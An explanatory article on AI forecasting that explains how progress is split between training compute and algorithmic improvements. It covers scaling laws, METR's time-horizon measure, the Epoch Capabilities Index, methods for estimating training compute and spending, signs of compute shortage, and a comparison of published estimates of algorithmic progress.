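# Compute and algorithms in AI forecasting: measuring what each contributes to progress

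## Why forecasters divide AI progress into compute and algorithms

Artificial intelligence systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers use more computing power, or compute, to build them, and they find methods that get better results from the same compute. Forecasters usually estimate these two contributions separately and then combine them, a practice older than today's chatbots. Separating the two is complicated because finding better methods also takes compute.

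### Operations, training and scaling laws

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. Readers easily confuse FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ of them, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need just under twelve days.

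Developers do arithmetic on this scale to train models. A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, the developer's computers feed text through the model, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. In later stages, developers have the model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

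A scaling law is a curve that relates training compute to performance. Researchers train models of many sizes, record the prediction error of each, and fit a line through the results. In its simplest form the law is

E = E₀ × (C / C₀)^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the error, E₀ and C₀ are the error and compute of some reference model, and b sets how steeply error falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 10%, which makes b about 0.046. If a model with 10²² FLOP of training has an error of 1.00, then 10²³ FLOP gives 0.90, 10²⁴ gives 0.81 and 10²⁵ gives 0.73. Each step brings the same proportional improvement and costs ten times as much as the one before.

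Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, draws a better method as a shift of the whole curve to the left, because the developer reaches the same capability with less compute. If a new method halves the requirement in the example above, the developer can get an error of 0.81 with 5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. Or the developer can still use 10²⁴ FLOP and get an error of about 0.78, which would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is a little misleading, since the usual measurements also include gains from better training data, and Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

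### Why growth rates add in logarithms

A better algorithm acts as a multiplier on compute, so the two growth rates multiply. Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, meaning that a fixed capability needs a third as much compute as it did the year before. After one year, a developer can do what would have taken 4 × 3 = 12 times the original compute with the old algorithms. After two years, the factor is 144. Forecasters call this combined measure of compute and algorithms "effective compute".

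Logarithms turn products into sums, which are easier to divide into shares. In this example, compute's factor of 4 has a base-10 logarithm of 0.60, and algorithms' factor of 3 has one of 0.48. Total progress is therefore 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 12, with 56% coming from compute and 44% from algorithms. Logarithms also suit the scaling law, in which multiplying compute by a given factor brings the same proportional improvement each time.

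On the hypothetical curve above, twelve times the effective compute lowers the error by only about 11%. Multiplying the gains from compute and algorithms also assumes that a new algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs, which is in some doubt.

### Two measures of capability

Prediction error is convenient for fitting curves, but it is nearly useless for judging what a model can do. Nobody can tell from an error of 0.81 whether a model will fix a bug in a program. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are easier to interpret, but new models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and the scores no longer distinguish them. Two measures avoid this problem in different ways.

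METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the agent's probability of success, p, as a function of human time, t:

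log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. METR gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

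The measure is attractive because it is expressed in time, but that also makes it easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and can be scored by a program, and the human times are for someone new to the project, without the background knowledge of an established employee. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of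 magnitude.

Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a flexible curve, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also note that the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurements for them.

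This matters more to forecasters who need the level of the time horizon than to those who need its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time is therefore safer to build on, although it could be off if METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

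The measure has also become less reliable as models have improved. Once models could solve most of the available tasks, METR (2026) found that its results were more sensitive to choices in the analysis; correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design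 evaluations for its own research, its staff found none good enough to use.

Epoch AI's measure gives up the readable unit in exchange for breadth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The statistical method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and choose the values that best reproduce the known scores under the rule

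score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have none in common, including models released years apart.

The ECI scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that conversion still holds, 14 points a year means that the time horizon doubles about every four months,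 which is close to METR's own latest figure. This agreement is some evidence that both measures track something real.

A single number hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates the index relative to performance on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Both fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

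Neither measure uses training compute or release dates in its fit, so a forecaster can study how capability has changed with compute without building the answer into the measurement. But the forecaster can't tell from the score alone whether a five-point rise came from a larger training run or better algorithms. Separating the two also requires knowing the training compute, which developers often do not publish.

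### What the division is for

Compute depends on infrastructure such as chip factories, power stations and data centres, which companies build and pay for years in advance. Forecasters can study how many chips manufacturers will be able to make, how much electricity will be available and how much money investors will provide. Algorithmic progress has no comparable advance investments to study, so forecasters have to extrapolate its pace from the past or derive it from a theory of research. Because the two estimates rely on different evidence, it makes sense to keep them separate.

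*Transformative AI and Compute* describes an influential early forecast that divided progress this way. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked when developers would be able to afford to train an AI that transforms the economy. She projected the price of a FLOP, the most anyone would spend on a training run, and algorithmic progress, then combined them. Each projection had its own evidence and its own limit; she capped spending, for example, at about 1% of the largest country's GDP. A later reader can therefore replace one projection and keep the others. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, an improvement of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI now thinks an improvement of several times a year is more likely.

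Replacing one entry at a time works only if the entries do not affect each other, and here they probably do. The developer in the earlier example has compute that grows 4x a year and algorithms that improve 3x a year, so its effective compute grows 12x a year. If a chip shortage cuts compute growth to 2x a year and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, effective compute grows 6x a year, a slowdown of 28% on a logarithmic scale. However, researchers test ideas by training models, and the shortage leaves them with less compute for experiments. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, algorithms improve only 1.7x a year, effective compute grows 3.5x a year, and overall progress slows by half. After five years, effective compute has grown by a factor of about 7,800 in the first case and 500 in the second.

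A forecast of this kind therefore depends on the answers to three questions. How much progress does a developer make by using more compute and changing nothing else? How much does the search for better algorithms depend on compute rather than researchers' labour? Can forecasters use past data to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, when compute has grown and algorithms have improved over the same years, in the same companies, and partly because of each other?

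## How compute use is measured, and when compute is a constraint

Each of these questions requires figures on compute use, which outsiders usually have to estimate from model sizes, chip counts, electricity supply or company accounts. These sources don't all measure the same thing, and high compute use does not by itself show that a developer would progress faster with more compute.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

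One method counts the arithmetic. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate is therefore

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

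The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the same model, equivalent to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 80 days. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Meta reported utilisation of around 40%. Multiplying chip time, peak speed and utilisation gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% above the first estimate. Some of the gap may come from work outside the main training run.

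Errors are much larger when the developer publishes less. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the chips they studied, and that range alone changes the estimate by more than a factor of two. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, they also had to estimate the amount of computation. Their median estimate of its training cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. It is reasonable to expect an error of about a factor of three in either direction for a model whose developer discloses little.

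Newer training methods make both estimates harder. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the first formula must include only those. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, most of the compute may go into generating the attempts, and developers rarely publish how many tokens those contained. Utilisation is also lower and less certain in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric midpoint of the second range is about a third of that of the first, so the choice of range substantially changes compute estimates for reasoning models.

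### Final runs, experiments and users

Developers use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments, and to serve users. Experiments here include generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. Research compute is the compute used for experiments and for final training runs, which produce the released models.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that serving users cost $1.8 billion that year. On these figures, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, serving users took about a quarter, and experiments took the remaining two-thirds.

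Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models that each company released, allowing a three-month delay between spending and release. They found that final training runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

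Both percentages are uncertain. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could remove only Hailuo's final runs from the calculation, not its experiments. Z.ai's disclosure covers fees to outside suppliers and omits hardware that Z.ai owns, so the share for final runs was probably below 12.3%. Still, experiments had a much larger estimated share than final runs at all three companies, despite their very different sizes.

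The best recent figure for Anthropic's compute spending covers both research and serving customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI has separated research from serving customers for 2025, but it relied on press reports of Anthropic's own projections, which are weaker evidence than financial accounts.

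The compute used in final training runs is a poor guide to research compute, even within one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion.

### Converting dollars to FLOP

Company accounts are in dollars, while scaling laws are in FLOP. Analysts convert one to the other with the hardware formula and a rental price:

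FLOP = (dollars / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, $100 million buys 50 million hours on a chip with the H100's peak speed, or 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Denain and Wu allow prices between $1.50 and $3.00. Across their ranges for price and utilisation, the same money buys from 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (highest price, lowest utilisation) to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (lowest price, highest utilisation), a nearly fivefold difference.

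The conversion also changes each use's share of compute. Experiments perform fewer operations per chip-hour than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find errors, and chips sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's experiments had half the utilisation of its final runs, then final runs would account for about 17% of the operations, compared with 9.6% of research spending.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this kind of conversion to estimate OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025. They took spending from OpenAI's tax returns and from Epoch AI, and they acknowledge guesswork about the chips, their utilisation and their prices. If the resulting estimates are off by the same proportion every year, the growth rate is unaffected, but an error that changes over time distorts it. For example, if utilisation had halved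 over those seven years and they had assumed it was constant, their estimates would overstate growth by about 10% a year.

They also assume that final training runs and experiments each keep a constant share of total compute, which lets one data series represent both. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 suggests that this assumption fails over short periods.

### How fast compute is growing

By late 2026, published growth rates for compute ranged from 2.5x to 5x a year, depending on what was measured. The main source is Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the largest individual machines.

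| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x (90% interval 4x to 6x) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | since 2023 | You |
| Installed capacity of all AI chips | 3.3x | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x (doubling every seven months) | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
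| New capacity (chips sold each quarter) | 2.5x | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5x | 2019 to 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

Installed capacity is the sum of past additions, so when additions start growing more slowly, its growth rate takes time to fall to the new rate. New capacity grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since. Suppose the industry starts with nothing, adds 1 unit in the first year and 6 in the second, and then adds 2.5 times the previous year's amount each year. The installed total would be 1, 7, 22, 60 and 153 units in successive years. Its annual growth would fall from 7x to 3.1x, 2.7x and 2.6x, approaching 2.5x. The average growth rate of installed capacity since 2022 is therefore probably higher than the current rate, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at 2.6x for the latest year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart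 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

Training compute grew by an average of 5x a year over six years, while the speed of the machines it runs on grew by 2.5x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the 2.5x to 1.6x more chips a year and 1.6x more speed per chip. The remaining factor of about two a year comes partly from longer training runs, and developers may also have improved utilisation or given a single run a larger share of their chips. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. For example, a three-month run that doubled in length every year would take two years after three doublings, and its algorithms would be obsolete by the time it finished. Growth in training compute will probably slow towards growth in capacity, and some of the slowdown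 may already have happened, since the 5x figure is a six-year average.

Spending figures also differ because a dollar buys more compute each year. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training runs grows 3.5x a year and that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2x a year, which is close to the measured growth. Anthropic's 4x growth in spending would likewise imply 6x growth in compute, but only if the prices it pays have fallen as fast as the cost of chip performance.

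A compute coefficient depends on which measure of compute is used. The ECI's recent rise of 14 points a year works out to 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute, or 35 points per tenfold increase in new capacity. Either coefficient can be used in a forecast, as long as it is applied to the measure it was calculated from. A forecaster who applies the 20-point coefficient from training runs to 2.5x annual growth in chip sales will predict a slowdown to 8 points a year, even if nothing has changed.

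### When compute binds

Compute is a constraint, or binds, when a little more of it would raise output noticeably while everything else stayed the same. The degree to which it binds is a ratio:

r = percentage rise in output / percentage rise in compute

If 10% more compute brings 5% more output, r is 0.5 and compute is clearly a constraint. If it brings only 0.2% more, r is 0.02 and compute hardly matters. No sharp boundary separates the two cases, and whether compute is a constraint also depends on which output is being measured. For example, a company can have too few chips to serve its customers while its researchers have plenty.

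A developer can keep nearly all its chips busy without being short of compute. For example, suppose developers A and B each have 10,000 chips and use them 95% of the time. A's researchers have 60 experiments waiting, many of them as promising as those already running. With 10% more chips, they would test more ideas each month and might find 7% more improvements, so r is 0.7. B's researchers test each idea as soon as they have it, then fill the remaining time by repeating old runs and trying settings that nobody expects to matter. Another 10% would mostly go to more of these runs and might add 0.5% to what they find, so r is 0.05. Both companies would report the same usage, but only A is short of compute. B would gain more from hiring people with ideas than from buying chips, and A might get some of the benefit of extra chips if its researchers chose experiments more carefully.

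A queue for chips is better evidence of a compute constraint than high use, but it isn't proof, because researchers who can use chips for free will submit experiments that they expect little from. A company without a queue might still learn more with more compute, since researchers who know that chips are scarce may propose only small experiments. Low utilisation doesn't rule out a constraint either. A chip that reaches 25% of its peak speed may be in use all day but spend most of that time waiting for data.

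Compute can be a binding constraint even when there is no shortage. A company that buys compute sensibly stops when another chip would be worth no more than its price, but that chip would still add to output, so r is normally above zero even when chips are plentiful. There is a shortage when a developer would buy more compute at the usual price but cannot get it.

### Signs of shortage

Outsiders cannot observe r, so they look for indirect signs, such as rental prices. A rising price means that buyers want more chip-hours than owners can supply at the old price, but it doesn't show whether the chip-hours are for research. Developers with multi-year contracts may not pay the current price. The price range that Denain and Wu use for a single type of chip is also wide enough to hide a large increase. Falling costs don't rule out a shortage either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described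 the cost of compute as plummeting, but also reported that the industry was not buying enough to meet demand, because usage was growing even faster.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. This is evidence about serving users and provides little evidence about research. Token supply can also grow faster than the supply of FLOP, because newer chips have improved in ways other than peak speed. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6x.

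Expensive short-term contracts are stronger evidence, because a company that pays extra to avoid waiting must value the compute above its usual price. Anthropic did this in 2026. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's filing, compute and infrastructure spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. The third-quarter total of $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term commitments, priced well above multi-year agreements for similar compute. With a hypothetical premium of 50%, the $9.9 billion would have bought only as much compute as $8.2 billion at multi-year prices, so the spending series would overstate Anthropic's compute by about a fifth.

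The contracts do not show that Anthropic's research was short of compute, because the company may have rented the extra chips mainly to serve paying customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. The contracts may also reflect poor planning more than lasting scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that underestimated demand in 2024 would have to rent at short notice in 2026.

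How companies divide chips between research and customers is also informative. If a developer turns customers away to keep its researchers supplied, it presumably values the research more than the lost sales, although contracts or a launch date can force the same decision. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to competitors, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX probably values the rent more than using those chips for its own models, but a company that needs cash might rent out chips even with experiments waiting. Time may have mattered as much as chips for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to train it on a larger scale because that would have taken longer in a competitive market.

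Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes commitments that reflect what Anthropic expects compute to be worth in later years. These commitments don't show whether its researchers are short of chips today. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's construction plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. If he is right, the more immediate limits are physical, such as chip production, memory and electric power.

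Physical limits apply to the industry as a whole, but one developer can still grow quickly by outbidding the others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that the data centres OpenAI used drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, growing about 3x a year. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been expanding faster than the industry. A power shortage could therefore slow the growth of the world's total compute while barely affecting these two. Power is an imperfect measure of compute, since newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI is also unsure whether OpenAI's figures include the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products.

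Memory can limit a developer that has plenty of arithmetic capacity. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation. If a developer's H800s spend much of their time waiting for data, a higher peak speed would help little. Faster memory would raise output, even though the chips' rated FLOP per second would stay the same.

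## How algorithmic progress is measured in units of compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves, because algorithms have no natural unit like the FLOP, which measures compute. This works for improvements as different as a new model design and a cleaner set of training texts, since both let a developer achieve more with the same chips.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

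Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score with its old training method, and 10²⁴ FLOP with a new one. The new method needs a third of the compute, so it has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. In general,

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new method

where both amounts buy the same performance.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference algorithm. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using a new method with a gain of 3, the run has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old method. If the developer then adds an improvement with a gain of 2, the accumulated gain is 6, and a run with the same training compute has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

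Multiplying gains is accurate only if the improvements do not overlap. For example, two techniques that both remove duplicated text from the training data save little more compute together than either does alone. The result also needs a stated reference method, because the run in the example counts as 3 × 10²⁵, 10²⁵ or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP depending on which of the three methods is the reference.

A single multiplier is also accurate only if the old and new scaling curves are parallel when compute is on a logarithmic scale. If the new method saves a factor of 2 at 10²² FLOP and a factor of 10 at 10²⁵, no single number describes the gain, and effective compute depends on the scale at which the gain was measured. Some important innovations behave like this, but published rates of progress are nearly always calculated as if the curves were parallel.

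The cleanest way to measure a gain is to train models of several sizes with both methods and compare the curves. Few outsiders can afford to do this at the scale of leading models, so most estimates of the overall rate rely on models that developers have already released. Some researchers report the result as an annual factor and others as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. The conversion is

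annual factor = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed result

One way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to track how much training compute models need to reach a fixed level of capability, such as 50% on some benchmark. The researcher lists every model that reaches that level, with its release date and training compute, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the rate of progress.

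Suppose the first model to score 50% on a benchmark used 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, a second used 3 × 10²⁴ in July, and a third used 10²⁴ in January 2025. The compute needed to score 50% fell tenfold in a year. A model that scored 50% in October 2024 using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not count toward this trend, because the July model had already done it with less.

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI used this approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They re-implemented open-source models that came after AlexNet, a 2012 model that classifies photographs, and measured how much compute each needed to match its accuracy. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this with Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer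 chips, which would have cut costs 11-fold over the same period.

AlexNet's developers had also trained it for longer than necessary. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the data, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x. Over seven years, this correction lowers the annual rate only from 1.7x to 1.6x, but over a single year it would cut the estimated rate by a third. Many later estimates use data spanning only a year or two, so they are far more sensitive to the choice of starting model.

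The measured rate of progress also depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown found that the 2017 transformer, the design behind most current language models, matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of almost 4x a year.

### Fitting performance to compute and date

Tracking only the models that set records discards most of the data. The alternative is to fit all the models with one equation in which performance depends on compute and release date. If two models have the same size and amount of training data but the newer one makes smaller errors, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

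Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their prediction errors on standard collections of text. They started from a common scaling law and let the value of each parameter and each token grow over time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the release date. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. Parameters become more useful at rate n, and tokens at rate d. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, algorithmic progress raises effective compute at a rate of n + d.

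The best fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites this range, rounded to 2x to 6x. This range is probably too narrow. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI and the study's lead author, now gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x for the same study, recalculated with updated data, around the same central estimate. The original paper also reported a wider interval. Ho and his co-authors tested about 90 versions of their equation, and when they pooled the ten that predicted best, the interval for the halving time was 1.5 to 17.6 months.

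The transformer had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of about 7x (interval 3x to 46x), equivalent to almost two years of average progress.

Ho and colleagues first estimated the shares of past progress due to algorithms and compute by extrapolating the growth rate of each. From 2014 to 2023, algorithms contributed as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the total. However, no model in their data matched an earlier model's performance using even 10,000 times less compute, so the 22,000-fold figure depends on the equation holding over the whole period.

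They also calculated how much of the reduction in error came from scale and how much from algorithms. These shares are harder to define, because the benefit of a better algorithm depends on how much compute the developer already has. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that introduces the changes in every possible order and averages what each one adds. By this measure, scale explains 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms 5% to 40%, depending on which models are compared. For example, scale accounts for 81% of the improvement from a typical 2012 language model to GPT-3. Even within one study, the share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on the unit used to measure progress.

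### Estimates from recent models

The 2024 study relied on prediction error and covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with combined benchmark scores. They related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, with the same algorithms, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained in several sizes with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Matching that rise through compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297 /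 0.168), or about 6, each year, which is their central estimate of algorithmic progress.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which is uncertain. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20 and imply 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12 and imply about 20x. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the past improvement, leaving more for algorithms, and each point of improvement is equivalent to more compute. Including statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x a year. The whole estimate relies on a slope fitted to only twelve models, four from each family.

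Ho et al. checked the result in two other ways. They tracked the least compute used to reach each of ten capability levels, which gave estimates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20x a year, with an interval of 7x to 40x.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimated higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For score levels five points apart, Scher tracked how the least compute used to reach each level fell from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered better measured was 57x, rounded to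 60× in the title.

Critics objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which they thought Meta and xAI had trained wastefully. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so these two models do not explain the result. The spread is a more serious problem, because rates at individual levels ran from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and a method this sensitive to an arbitrary choice of level cannot support a precise figure. Scher also treats the figure as imprecise, and expects about 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. One critic disagreed with Scher more about what the number measures than about its size. Asked to forecast the same measurement a year ahead for one level, the critic expected a 13-fold fall and Scher expected a 20-fold fall.

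In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This estimate covers all training, including the stages after pre-training. He thinks the evidence is poor and says his numbers might change from one day to the next. He argues that the rate is at least several times a year because different methods and individual comparisons support that conclusion. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Based on how GPT models' scores rise with compute, that improvement implies a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

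The table also includes estimates from 2026 that the rest of this section explains.

| Source | Method and data | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Least compute, image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted equation, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8x–6.3x, later 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Slope within model families | 6x | 1x–50x |
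| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Least compute, ten capability levels | 10x | 2x–400x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x–40x |
| MIRI | Least compute, 2023–2025 | 16x–57x | 2x–200x (Scher's 80% interval for the next year) |
| Anson Ho at Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature, all training | 10x | 2x–50x |
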